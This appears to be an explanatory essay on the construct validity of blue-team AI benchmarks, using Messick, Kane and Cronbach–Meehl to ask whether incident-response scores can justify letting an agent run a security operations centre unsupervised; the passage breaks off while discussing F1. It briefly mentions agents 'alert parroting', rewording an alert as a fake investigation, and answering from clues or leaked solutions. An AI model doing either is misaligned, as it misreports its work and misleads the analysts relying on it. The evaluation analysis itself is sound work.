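# Construct validity of blue-team AI benchmarks: do incident-response scores show that an agent can run a security operations centre?

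## What does a security operations centre do, and what do blue-team benchmarks test?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, tools and procedures an organisation uses to watch its computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Its defenders are called the blue team. A red team attacks the systems, usually by invitation, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Much of a SOC's work is incident response, which means detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from attacks.

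In 2025 and 2026, researchers at universities and technology companies published a series of blue-team benchmarks. These are standard tests that give an AI agent part of the work of a security operations centre (SOC), such as judging an alert or tracing an intrusion, and report a score. Security teams have to decide how much of this work to hand over, and the largest step would be to let an agent run the whole SOC with humans only supervising. Whether a score can support that step is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a test score. The concept comes from psychological and educational testing, where Samuel Messick developed an influential account of it. Applying it to a SOC requires a fairly concrete picture of the job and the tests.

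### One alert, from detection to recovery

*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the work with an example set in December 2024. A computer inside a company's network starts making odd DNS requests, repeatedly looking up a name it should not need. DNS is the system that turns a name, such as a website's, into a network address. The company's SIEM (security information and event management system) raises an alert. A SIEM gathers the organisation's telemetry, meaning the logs, alerts, network records and other data that a SOC collects. It runs detection rules over that data and lets analysts search it. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) assumes that SIEM alerts come late, fire on harmless activity and miss some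 real attacks.

An analyst now has to decide whether to close the alert or escalate it for further investigation. This is alert triage, the job of tier 1, which is usually staffed by junior analysts. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, put the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Many of the rest are what they call benign triggers, where the rule worked as intended but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. The odd DNS requests might come from software that the IT department installed last week. The alert doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the analyst has to search the surrounding telemetry. Wrongly escalating an alert wastes some of a colleague's time, but wrongly closing one is worse because it may get no further review, and the attacker can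 carry on.

If the analyst escalates, the case goes to tier 2, and perhaps later to tier 3, for deeper analysis. Cai and colleagues describe tier-1 work as following well-defined rules, and tier-2 work as vaguer, relying on opinions that analysts form over years of experience. In the DNS case, the investigation finds an email with an attachment that looks like an invoice. Opening the attachment ran a disguised script in PowerShell, a Windows command language. The script loaded a program into memory, which surveyed the machine, stole login credentials and used Windows file sharing to move to other computers.

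Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, reviewed incidents by hand to see how analysts get from an alert to an account of what happened. An analyst starts with an alert or an entity, such as an account or an address, finds other events connected with it, takes new entities from those events, and repeats. The work rarely follows a single sequence of steps. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) uses a ransomware attack to show an analyst pursuing several questions at once, such as which address scanned the network, what someone downloaded, and how the attacker avoided detection. Each question may need its own line of inquiry in different files.

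Containment means stopping the attack from spreading, for example by disconnecting infected machines from the network, or by blocking the attacker's domain and resetting the stolen passwords. Meng and colleagues point out that a team cannot do this well until it has reconstructed the attacker's path. If it isolates the first computer but leaves a stolen password working, the attacker can come back through another one. Containment also disrupts normal work. Disconnecting a file server cuts off everyone who needs the files, so somebody has to weigh the security gain against the lost business.

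The next stage is recovery, in which the team removes whatever the attacker left behind to get back in, restores damaged systems and data, and fixes the weakness that let the attack start. In a large incident these stages overlap. Cai and colleagues stress that several security teams work in real time on tasks that feed into one another. Analysts also do threat hunting, which means looking for attackers without an alert to start from.

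### What an agent is, and what a harness is

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is an LLM combined with software, called the harness, that lets it work in steps and use tools. The harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory and step limits, and any division of the work among several agents.

In a simple example from Jajodia and colleagues, the agent has to find out whether a recording of network traffic contains a port scan, in which an attacker tries one port after another on a machine to see which services respond. The model writes a short plan and requests a command shell, which the harness opens. The model then writes a command for tshark, a program that reads traffic recordings. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which shows one address trying to connect to another on many different ports. The model now either answers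 or plans another command. This cycle of thought, action and observation is called ReAct, and Wu and colleagues and Tsegai and colleagues also test versions of it.

The harness can also affect what information reaches the model. Security tools can produce far more text than a model can take in. When the output passes a set limit, the harness used by Jajodia and colleagues splits it into segments and has an LLM summarise them in order, carrying the summary forward each time. If a summary omits an important line, the model planning the next step never receives it.

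A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and studies usually hold one of them constant. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 23 models in a single harness, OpenCode, so the models can be compared with one another. In their main comparison, Tsegai and colleagues instead kept one model, GPT-4.1, and changed how the agent organised its work, from a single pass with at most three tool calls to three separate investigations followed by a majority vote.

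### The autonomy claim

Cai and colleagues want to test incident response in which "humans only serve as a supervisor" and AI systems "do the whole job". The autonomy claim is that an agent can run a SOC with humans only supervising.

This is a strong claim, because running a SOC means dealing with everything that comes in, including dull alerts and attacks that nobody anticipated, for as long as the organisation has systems to protect. In the DNS case, the agent would have to decide whether to close the alert, when it had investigated enough, and which machines to disconnect. The meaning of "only supervising" is less clear, and Cai and colleagues do not define it. A reasonable reading is that people set the aims, watch the results and can step in, but do not check each decision before it takes effect. A supervisor who has to approve every containment action is still doing part of the analyst's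 job, so a SOC that works that way does not test the claim of autonomy.

Several weaker claims are easy to mistake for the claim that an agent can run a SOC. An agent may help an analyst, by summarising an alert or drafting a search, while the analyst makes all the decisions. Cai and colleagues (March 2026) considered this current best practice. An agent may also close some alerts itself, perhaps the most common harmless kinds, and pass on the rest. Or it may investigate fully and write a report, which an analyst reviews before anyone acts on it. An agent could do any of these very well and still be unfit to run the SOC. An agent that misses one intrusion in ten may be a great help to an analyst who catches the misses, but without that analyst, the attackers it misses would stay in the network.

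Benchmark developers differ in what they claim their scores show. Jajodia and colleagues test for the competence of a junior analyst because, they argue, higher-tier work depends heavily on human judgement and leaves little room for full automation. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) warns against treating its scores as literal forecasts of performance in production and offers them as a relative signal for comparing two systems. Two other groups claim, or come close to claiming, that a test score can show an agent is ready to work autonomously. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) sets a pass mark that it calls the minimum bar for deploying an agent in a SOC unsupervised. Cai and colleagues argue that a system which does remarkably well on their benchmark should do remarkably well in real blue-team operations.

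### Eight benchmarks

Most of these benchmarks draw their questions or tasks from scenarios, each a single simulated or replayed incident. In all of them, the agent is not shown the ground truth, the answers used to score it. The benchmarks differ widely in how much of the searching the agent must do itself.

CyberSOCEval, which Meta and the security company CrowdStrike released in September 2025, consists of multiple-choice questions and involves no searching. Deason and colleagues ran malicious programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off test machine, and recorded what the programs did. An LLM wrote questions about the recordings, and experts checked and edited them, leaving 609. Another 588 questions concern 45 published reports on attackers and their methods, which the model receives as page images. A question can have several correct options, and the model gets credit only if it picks all of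 them and no others.

SIABench (March 2026) comes from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency. It gives the agent tools, but the evidence is already selected. Jajodia and colleagues took 25 investigations from websites that train junior analysts, with 229 questions about files such as traffic recordings, memory dumps and suspicious documents. They rewrote questions that gave too much away. For example, instead of asking for the address behind a port scan, they ask whether there is any evidence of one. They count the correct answers in each investigation and the investigations in which every answer is correct. In a separate part, the agent has to classify 135 alerts, 55 of them true and 80 false, each supplied with a segment of network traffic.

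ExCyTIn-Bench, a project led from Pennsylvania State University and Microsoft, specifies what the agent should look for in each question but requires it to find the evidence itself. Wu and colleagues simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected 57 tables of logs. For each attack, they built a graph linking every alert to the entities it mentions. To make a question, they picked two alerts, gave the agent the first alert and related entities as background, and asked for an entity linked to the second. The agent writes database queries until it submits an answer or runs out of steps. The method yielded 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test set.

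A correct answer in ExCyTIn-Bench scores 1. A wrong answer can receive partial credit if it contains intermediate steps from the reference solution. The last step before the answer adds 0.4, the one before that adds 0.4² = 0.16, and each earlier step adds 0.4 times as much as the step after it. An agent that reports the last two steps but misses the answer scores 0.56. Partial credit is always less than two thirds, the limit of the sum 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + …. Because of partial credit, an agent's average reward can be higher than the proportion of questions it answers correctly.

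ALERT-BENCH (October 2026) is the benchmark closest to a tier-1 analyst's work. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded company telemetry, which included a multi-stage attack, through Wazuh, a working SIEM. They took 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 related to the attack and 1,022 benign. The agent sees one alert at a time, with no evidence attached. It can search or summarise the telemetry in four ways and consult a list of the machines on the network. It then escalates or dismisses the alert and justifies its decision. The measures include the share of attack alerts that the agent wrongly dismisses and the share of all alerts that it escalates to analysts. The second measure is needed because an agent could avoid every miss by escalating everything.

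Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) built *SIR-Bench* from incident records at Amazon Web Services, where they work. They extracted 129 anonymised incident patterns, replayed them in cloud accounts with real attack actions, and used an LLM to generate variations, which security engineers reviewed. The benchmark has 794 cases, of which 475 are real attacks and 319 are false alarms. In each case, the agent has to decide whether the attack is real and report what it found. To guard against what they call alert parroting, in which an agent rewords the alert and presents that as an investigation, they score triage and findings separately. They also count how many of the findings the engineers expected both go beyond the alert's content and appear in the agent's report. A finding matches if its wording overlaps enough with the engineers' version. Their combined triage score weights detecting real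 attacks nine times as heavily as rejecting false alarms.

The Cyber Defense Benchmark (April 2026) tests threat hunting. Chona and colleagues give the agent a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no guiding questions or hints, and the agent must flag the exact timestamps of malicious events. The records come from real recordings of 106 attack procedures, with times shifted and names disguised. The evaluation combines 105 of these procedures into 26 campaigns. The ground truth comes from detection rules written in Sigma, a standard format. To pass, an agent must find at least half of the malicious events under every tactic in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the security vendor Simbian developed the test, and agents also receive a threat briefing at the start.

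SecRespond (July 2026), from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tests what an agent does after an attacker has succeeded. Wang and colleagues attacked ten cloud machines over real network protocols, choosing attacks that resembled those on 372 real compromised machines, and then froze the disks. The agent gets a read-only copy of a disk, along with a security product's alerts, vulnerability scans and configuration checks. It writes a progress file and four reports: an intrusion report, a vulnerability report, a configuration risk report, and a remediation plan with reference commands. It does not carry out the plan. Because the output is free text, three LLM judges (language models that grade another model's written answers) mark it against 280 checkpoints written by security experts, which cover both finding problems and planning fixes.

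SOC-bench is the most ambitious of the eight, and the least tested. Cai and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University, published it in March 2026 as a conceptual design, without results. It takes a single ransomware incident, modelled on the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, and divides the response into five tasks, with scoring largely at intervals of 30 minutes:

- Fox is early detection. At each stage the agent judges whether scattered signs on different machines add up to a large coordinated attack, and whether it looks like ransomware. Full marks require the right conclusion and evidence for it.
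- Goat is file-system forensics. The agent works out which files the attackers have encrypted, how badly each machine is affected, whether anyone tampered with the backup snapshots and which process did the encrypting. Naming the right directory but not the right file earns part of the marks.
- Mouse concerns data theft. The agent reports whether data left the network, when that began (to within five minutes), how much went (to within ten gigabytes), from which machines and over which protocols.
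- Tiger asks the agent to reconstruct the attack as a graph of events and to trace it to its entry point. The entry point carries half of the 100 points.
- Panda is containment. At each stage the agent recommends what to isolate or block, and explains the trade-offs. Doing nothing can be the right recommendation, and bad ones lose points.

The tasks depend on one another, as they would in a real incident, but the agent gets no hint of how. Cai and colleagues argue that combining existing single-task benchmarks would not reproduce this, because independently built tests lack the connections that real tasks have. They also score only outcomes, not how the agent reached them, since an AI system might have a better way of working than people do.

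Other benchmarks cover related work. CyberTeam, by Meng and colleagues, guides models through 30 threat-analysis tasks, and Microsoft's CTI-REALM tests agents on writing detection rules.

The case counts in the table can be far larger than the number of separate attacks behind them. All 1,247 alerts in ALERT-BENCH come from one scenario, and the 589 test questions in ExCyTIn-Bench come from eight.

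| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must produce | Scenarios and size | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval, Deason and colleagues | A malware recording or a threat report, with a question | Multiple-choice answers | 609 malware questions; 588 questions on 45 reports | Credit only for exactly the right set of options |
| SIABench, Jajodia and colleagues | Selected files and command-line tools | Answers to questions; a true-or-false verdict on each alert | 25 investigations with 229 questions; 135 alerts | Correct answers, fully solved investigations, correct verdicts |
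| ExCyTIn-Bench, Wu and colleagues | A starting alert, a question and 57 searchable log tables | One answer | 8 attacks; 589 test questions | 1 for the answer, partial credit for intermediate steps |
| ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues | One alert and search access to a live SIEM | Escalate or dismiss, with a justification | 1 four-day scenario; 1,247 alerts | Missed attacks, precision, share of alerts sent to analysts |
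| SIR-Bench, Begimher and colleagues | An alert and access to a cloud account's telemetry | A real-or-false verdict and a list of findings | 129 incident patterns; 794 cases | Triage accuracy, plus findings beyond the alert |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark, Chona and colleagues | 75,000–135,000 searchable Windows log records | Timestamps of malicious events | 26 campaigns from 105 attack procedures | Share of malicious events found, by tactic |
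| SecRespond, Wang and colleagues | A disk copy, alerts and scan results | Four reports and a progress file | 10 compromised machines; 280 checkpoints | LLM judges, for detection and for planning |
| SOC-bench, Cai and colleagues | Telemetry and other SOC data from a ransomware incident, in stages | Separate outputs for five linked tasks | 1 incident; 5 tasks | Points against ground truth, with deductions in some tasks |

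## What does Messick's framework require of a test?

An agent that does well on benchmarks like these has judged some alerts, flagged some timestamps and picked some correct options. Anyone who concludes that it can run a SOC is inferring a general ability from a sample of behaviour. Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and developed the theory of construct validity to deal with it.

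### Measuring something that nobody can observe directly

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what developers should investigate before they publish a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained the committee's four types of validity. Researchers establish predictive validity by comparing test scores with a later outcome, such as success in a job, and concurrent validity by comparing them with another measure from about the same time. A test has content validity if its items are a good sample of the tasks the researcher cares about. Construct validity was a new type, which researchers need when no outcome or set of tasks is good enough to define the quality they want to measure.

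Running a SOC is such a case. The number of successful attacks is an obvious but flawed measure, because an organisation with no recorded breaches may have excellent defenders, few enemies, or defenders who missed everything. Expert ratings have problems too. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who calls a patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better evidence of rigidity than an answer on the test that the rating is supposed to check.

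Their solution was to define a construct by its place in a theory. Anxiety, for example, gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. They called this web of laws a nomological network. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two things rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.) That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But a psychologist who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Suppose further studies show that the test correlates at 0.45 with how tense students seem to their fraternity brothers and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.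 This pattern fits a test of anxiety much better than a test of ambition.

A conclusion about construct validity is a matter of degree. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a supposed test of creativity, assuming that creativity is independent of knowledge. If scores correlate at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores is unrelated to creativity. If they correlate at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 0.60² = 36%. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%, and more studies would narrow the range.

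When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the study, and a developer is free to choose which to repair. Cronbach and Meehl were stricter with people who use tests. They wrote that a user has no justification for basing final decisions on the scores until the evidence is available. This applies to a head of security who is considering removing the human reviewers from a SOC.

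### One judgement instead of several types

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, broadened construct validity from one type of validity to cover all of it. He set out the theory in a book-length report, *Validity* (1987), and in a 1989 handbook chapter with the same title. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) is shorter and adds detail on tests in which people perform realistic tasks.

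When Messick wrote, validity was usually divided into three types: content, criterion (which combines predictive and concurrent) and construct. He objected that people treated these as substitutes, so that a developer could establish one and skip the rest. For example, the developer of a triage benchmark might call it valid because ten analysts said the alerts looked realistic. Their opinion is useful, but it doesn't show how agents reach their answers or whether high scorers catch more intruders. In Messick's theory, the old types become kinds of evidence for a single judgement of construct validity. He did not make any one kind compulsory. If data on outcomes are impossible to get, the developer has to rely more on the other evidence and give users a convincing argument that it is sufficient.

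Messick treats validity as a judgement about a particular interpretation of test scores and the actions people base on it, not about the test alone. Cronbach and Meehl had already written: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick's reason was that a score depends on the questions, who answers them and the conditions, so the same test can support one conclusion but not another. Whether CyberSOCEval is valid therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from its scores. Those scores might be good enough to compare two systems roughly, as Deason and colleagues intend, but far too weak to justify leaving an agent unsupervised.

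This also means that validation is never quite finished, because an interpretation of scores that holds for one group of test-takers may not hold for another. For a benchmark, each new model or harness is a new group. Messick wrote that his principles apply to scores for groups, objects and institutions as well as people, so it is reasonable to apply them to software, though some assumptions that are safe to make about humans don't hold for LLM agents.

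Using a score takes more evidence than interpreting it. Good evidence that a score reflects triage skill supports that interpretation, but before a particular SOC acts on the score, Messick would also want evidence that the test is relevant to that SOC and that the benefits of testing outweigh the drawbacks. He also paid attention to labels, because the name of a construct often carries a value judgement that prompts people to act. The same number could be called "accuracy on 1,247 replayed alerts" or "SOC readiness", but only the second name would suggest to a manager that the night shift can be cut.

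### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Messick names two main threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, which occurs when a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Suppose that in a test of incident response, the agent only has to judge whether a recording of odd DNS requests shows malicious activity. It never has to find the email that started the attack or decide which computers to disconnect, so an agent that is very bad at both can get full marks.

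The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the ability being tested. It can make a test too hard, as when an agent finds the malicious login but loses the mark because the grading program doesn't accept its date format. It can also make a test too easy. If the attacker's program sits in a folder called "attack_simulation", or the model was trained on a published solution, the agent can answer without investigating. Messick warns that realistic simulations are especially prone to this problem because their rich context contains many clues.

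Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the claim the scores are meant to support. Difficulty with writing database queries lowers an agent's score on ExCyTIn-Bench. That difficulty is irrelevant if a researcher is measuring judgement about attacks, but not if the claim is that the agent can run a SOC, where analysts search logs all day. Messick gives a similar example from schools, where skill in explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader "mathematical power".

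Messick adds that both threats are present in every test. In a blue-team benchmark, they may well bias scores in opposite directions. Leaving out containment makes an agent look better than it is, while overly strict grading makes it look worse. These errors may not cancel, so neither a high nor a low score proves whether the agent is competent.

### Six questions for a blue-team benchmark

To organise the evidence, Messick distinguishes six aspects of construct validity. Each leads to a question about a benchmark with several tasks.

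The content aspect concerns the relevance, coverage and technical quality of the tasks. To judge whether the tasks cover every important part of a SOC's work, somebody first has to define the boundaries of that work, for instance by a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in the job do. Messick points out that the most common activities and those that distinguish experts usually call for different tasks. The difference is large in a SOC, because good analysts distinguish themselves on the rare alerts that look harmless but aren't. A benchmark that samples only by frequency would contain almost none of those alerts.

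Coverage on paper is not enough, because a test-taker may solve a task by some route the developer never intended. This is the concern of the substantive aspect, which calls for a theory of how people do the task and for evidence that test-takers really do it that way. Messick mentions records of people thinking aloud, eye movements and response times. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the log of its commands and queries. Cronbach and Meehl give an example of what such study can turn up: a researcher found that a single navy aptitude test drew on two separate abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. *When an agent gives the right answer, did it get there by investigating?*

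For the structural aspect, the issue is whether the scoring matches the structure of the ability. Most tests add or average marks, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. If someone averaged five SOC tasks, an agent with 100% on four of them and zero on containment would score 80%. In a real ransomware attack, its flawless account of what happened would not stop the encryption. *Does the benchmark combine task scores in the way that the tasks combine in a real SOC?*

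The generalisability aspect concerns whether the agent would get a similar score on another attack, in another organisation, on a second run or from a different grader. According to Messick, realistic tasks create a dilemma because they take so long that a test can contain only a few. SOC-bench can show more about how an agent handles the benchmark's single incident, while CyberSOCEval's short questions cover a broader sample of tasks that are less like the job.

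The external aspect is about how scores relate to things outside the test. They should agree with other measures of the same ability, which psychologists call convergent evidence. They should also differ from measures of other abilities, which is discriminant evidence. If a defence benchmark ranked agents in exactly the same order as a general programming test, it would be hard to argue that it measured anything special to defence. Comparisons with performance in the job matter most for practical decisions. *Do agents with higher scores do better in real SOCs?*

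The last aspect, the consequential one, covers what happens when people act on scores, whether they intended it or not. Messick did not hold that any bad result makes a test invalid. He distinguished harm that comes from a fault in the test from harm that would follow even if the scores were accurate. Suppose a SOC relies on an agent with a high score and suffers a long intrusion through its cloud accounts, which the benchmark never covered. That harm comes from construct underrepresentation and counts against the validity of the score. Suppose instead that the agent works perfectly, the SOC stops hiring junior analysts, and ten years later nobody is experienced enough to supervise it. This is a serious problem, but of policy and not of measurement. *If an organisation acts on the score and something goes wrong, is a fault in the test to blame?*

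### From "the agent scored X" to "the agent can run this SOC"

Six separate questions don't show where a particular argument fails. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Michael Kane (2013) describes a method for writing the argument out. A researcher first states every claim between the test-taker's answers and the final decision, then evaluates each one. Four kinds of inference usually connect these claims: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

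The table shows the steps from a hypothetical agent's score on ALERT-BENCH to the conclusion that the agent can work alone. The agent wrongly dismisses 9 of the 225 attack alerts, a miss rate of 4%, and escalates few harmless ones.

| Inference | What it concludes | What has to be true | Aspects that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The agent's verdicts deserve a miss rate of 4% | The labels are right, and the marks reward good triage and nothing else | Content, substantive, structural |
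| Generalisation | It would miss about 4% on other alerts of this kind | The alerts are a fair sample, and a second run gives a similar result | Content, generalisability |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well at the real work of a SOC | The test includes what makes the real work hard, and scores go with results on the job | Content, substantive, external |
| Decision | The SOC can stop reviewing its verdicts | The remaining errors are tolerable, and no better arrangement is available | Structural, external, consequential |

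If one inference fails, the conclusion fails with it, however strong the evidence for the others. Researchers can easily confuse generalisation with extrapolation. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the examinations body Cambridge Assessment, explains the difference. Generalisation is a conclusion about the tasks that the test might reasonably have included, which Kane calls the universe of generalisation, while extrapolation is a conclusion about performance in a wider domain. For the invented agent, the universe of generalisation includes more alerts replayed from similar recorded telemetry, but not a live week in a SOC, where alerts arrive in bursts, the attacker reacts to what the defenders do, and the firewall is changed without notice. Adding another thousand replayed alerts to the benchmark would strengthen the generalisation but not the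 extrapolation.

The decision requires a standard for acceptable performance as well as a prediction. A miss rate of 4% may be acceptable if every intrusion sets off dozens of alerts and escalating one is enough to expose the intrusion, but it is disastrous if the nine missed alerts were the only signs of a second break-in. Messick suggests comparing a proposed use with its alternatives. The obvious alternative here is the same agent with an analyst who checks the alerts it dismisses.

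Weaker claims need less evidence. A buyer who uses CyberSOCEval as Deason and colleagues recommend has to assume only that the system with the higher score will also do better at work. The claim that an agent can run a security operations centre needs more evidence because it depends on how well the agent would perform there.

Messick thought that writing out the argument helped researchers decide which evidence to collect first, but that the argument could easily omit an assumption. His example was Kane's 1992 analysis of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions behind the test, but none dealt explicitly with the structure of the score, even though a total mark can hide a student's complete lack of some algebra skills if the student is good at others. The six aspects are useful here as a check for missing steps.

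### Objections to the framework

Some theorists think validity is much simpler than this. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer would be valid because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the mercury expand. On this view, correlations with other measures are irrelevant to validity, and researchers should study how the attribute produces the score.

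This condition is hard for an AI system to meet. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2026) doubts that there is a clear meaning to saying a model possesses reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who look inside models for the mechanisms behind their behaviour have mostly found them for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling where a place is. The ability to run a SOC is even less likely than reasoning to be an inner attribute, because it combines many skills and depends partly on the harness. A strict follower of Borsboom and colleagues might conclude that no benchmark could measure it.

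That conclusion does not rule out the autonomy claim, which is about what an agent will do in a SOC, whether or not a single inner attribute explains it. But their advice to study the causes of scores is good, and agents are much easier to experiment on than people. Cronbach and Meehl cite a study in which patients did worse on a maze test after brain operations but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. The researcher took this as evidence that the maze was the better measure of planning. With an agent, a researcher can rerun the same test without the search tool, and if the score stays the same, it did not depend on searching.

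The consequential aspect has drawn a different objection. Cizek (2016) argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" has come to refer to two incompatible concerns, how well evidence supports the meaning of scores and how well it supports their use. A triage score may be accurate even if the decision to dismiss the analysts is foolish, and calling the test "invalid" would not make clear whether the problem lay in the score or the decision. Messick answered critics of this kind by saying that values had always been part of testing and that his theory only made them explicit. The profession has largely kept meaning and use together. Shepard (2016) notes in *Evaluating test validity* that the current American standards for testing define validity in terms of interpretations of scores for proposed uses.

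This disagreement matters little for the autonomy claim, which combines an interpretation (the agent has the ability) with a use (taking humans out of the decisions). Anyone who makes the claim has to defend both, whatever they call the second defence. Cizek's distinction is still useful, because good evidence about what a score means can easily be mistaken for evidence that the score is safe to act on.

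Freiesleben makes a more constructive objection. He thinks LLM researchers should go back to Cronbach and Meehl, because Messick and Kane concentrate on what people infer from a score and give little help in working out what the construct is. That is a weakness when the construct is as contested as reasoning. He proposes that before researchers build any benchmark, they draw up a nomological network that lists the tasks making up the ability and states how it relates to other abilities. They then build and check a test for each task, run many models on all the tests, and see whether the correlations match the network. For reasoning, he would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported hierarchy of human mental abilities that links reasoning to working memory. If a model did extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, either the tests or the theory would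 need revision, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

A network for SOC work might include the claims that agents which reconstruct attacks well also choose better containment measures, and that skill at triage is largely unrelated to knowing the names of famous viruses. Cai and colleagues' account helps build part of this network, but it describes how SOC tasks depend on one another within one incident, not which skills go together across agents.

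Psychologists have rarely carried out this programme. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben fairly replies that giving the same people dozens of tests is difficult, whereas running one more benchmark on the same model is easy. A harder problem is that even a well-confirmed network does not settle whether to act on the scores. Scores could fit it perfectly while every agent on the market missed too many intrusions to work alone. Freiesleben accepts that the different accounts can complement each other, and that his would need ideas from Messick's tradition to address the legal or ethical implications of scores. With the autonomy claim, people are already proposing to act on the scores, so Messick and Kane provide the better overall framework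 for it. A nomological network would be a good way to define "running a SOC".

### How far LLM benchmarks meet these standards

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review so far of LLM benchmarks in general. It began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each one defined, tested and scored its subject. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers. Their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the paper's percentages mean little. The sample leaves out specialist security venues and benchmarks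 that companies released without peer review. It shows the field's usual practice just before the blue-team benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 appeared.

On content, Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data.

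The evidence on scoring and generalisability is thinner. In 61.2% of the papers, the ability being tested had several components, which the reviewers recommend measuring separately. Only 16.0% of the papers included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results. In the rest, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference between models or chance.

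Of the papers, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on similar subjects, 32.4% with human performance and 31.2% with a more realistic setting, which are the comparisons that bear on the external aspect. Overall, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues counted leniently, including papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, but they still found a weakness of some kind in almost every paper.

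Their eight recommendations include defining the subject precisely, sampling tasks representatively, checking whether test items have leaked into training data, and analysing errors. None covers the consequences of acting on a score. That omission probably does little harm for a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. But the Cyber Defense Benchmark comes with a pass mark for deploying agents unsupervised, and a SOC that relied on that mark would need to know what happens to the attacks a passing agent misses.

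## Which assumptions about human test-takers fail for an LLM agent?

Messick meant his principles to cover objects and institutions as well as people, but most of the experience behind them comes from testing people. An employer who reads a candidate's exam result assumes, among other things, that the person who turns up for work is the person who sat the exam. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to LLMs with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may well show a number, but nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot was dead.

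Their complaint is about psychological and educational tests, which developers calibrate on a defined human population. It applies only partly to the blue-team benchmarks, because researchers designed most of them for AI from the start. It applies most closely to SIABench, which takes its investigations from websites that train junior analysts. A person who can solve all 25 investigations is probably ready for a junior job. Drawing the same conclusion about an agent relies on four assumptions that are usually safe for people.

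### The score belongs to one stable person

People keep their abilities when they move from the exam room to the workplace. An analyst who triages alerts well with one company's search tools will usually manage with another's after some practice, so an employer can treat the exam result as a measure of the person's ability and rely on it for years.

An agent's score belongs to a model and a harness together. ALERT-BENCH shows how much the harness can matter, because Tsegai and colleagues gave the same model, GPT-4.1, the same 1,247 alerts and the same search tools under six agent designs. Their main measure is F1, which combines precision, the share of escalated alerts that really are attack-related, with recall, the share of attack-related alerts that the agent escalates:

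F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. An agent that escalated every alert would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 225/1,247 = 0.18. The ordinary average of the two is 0.59, but F1 is 0.31. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a SOC, since a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm.

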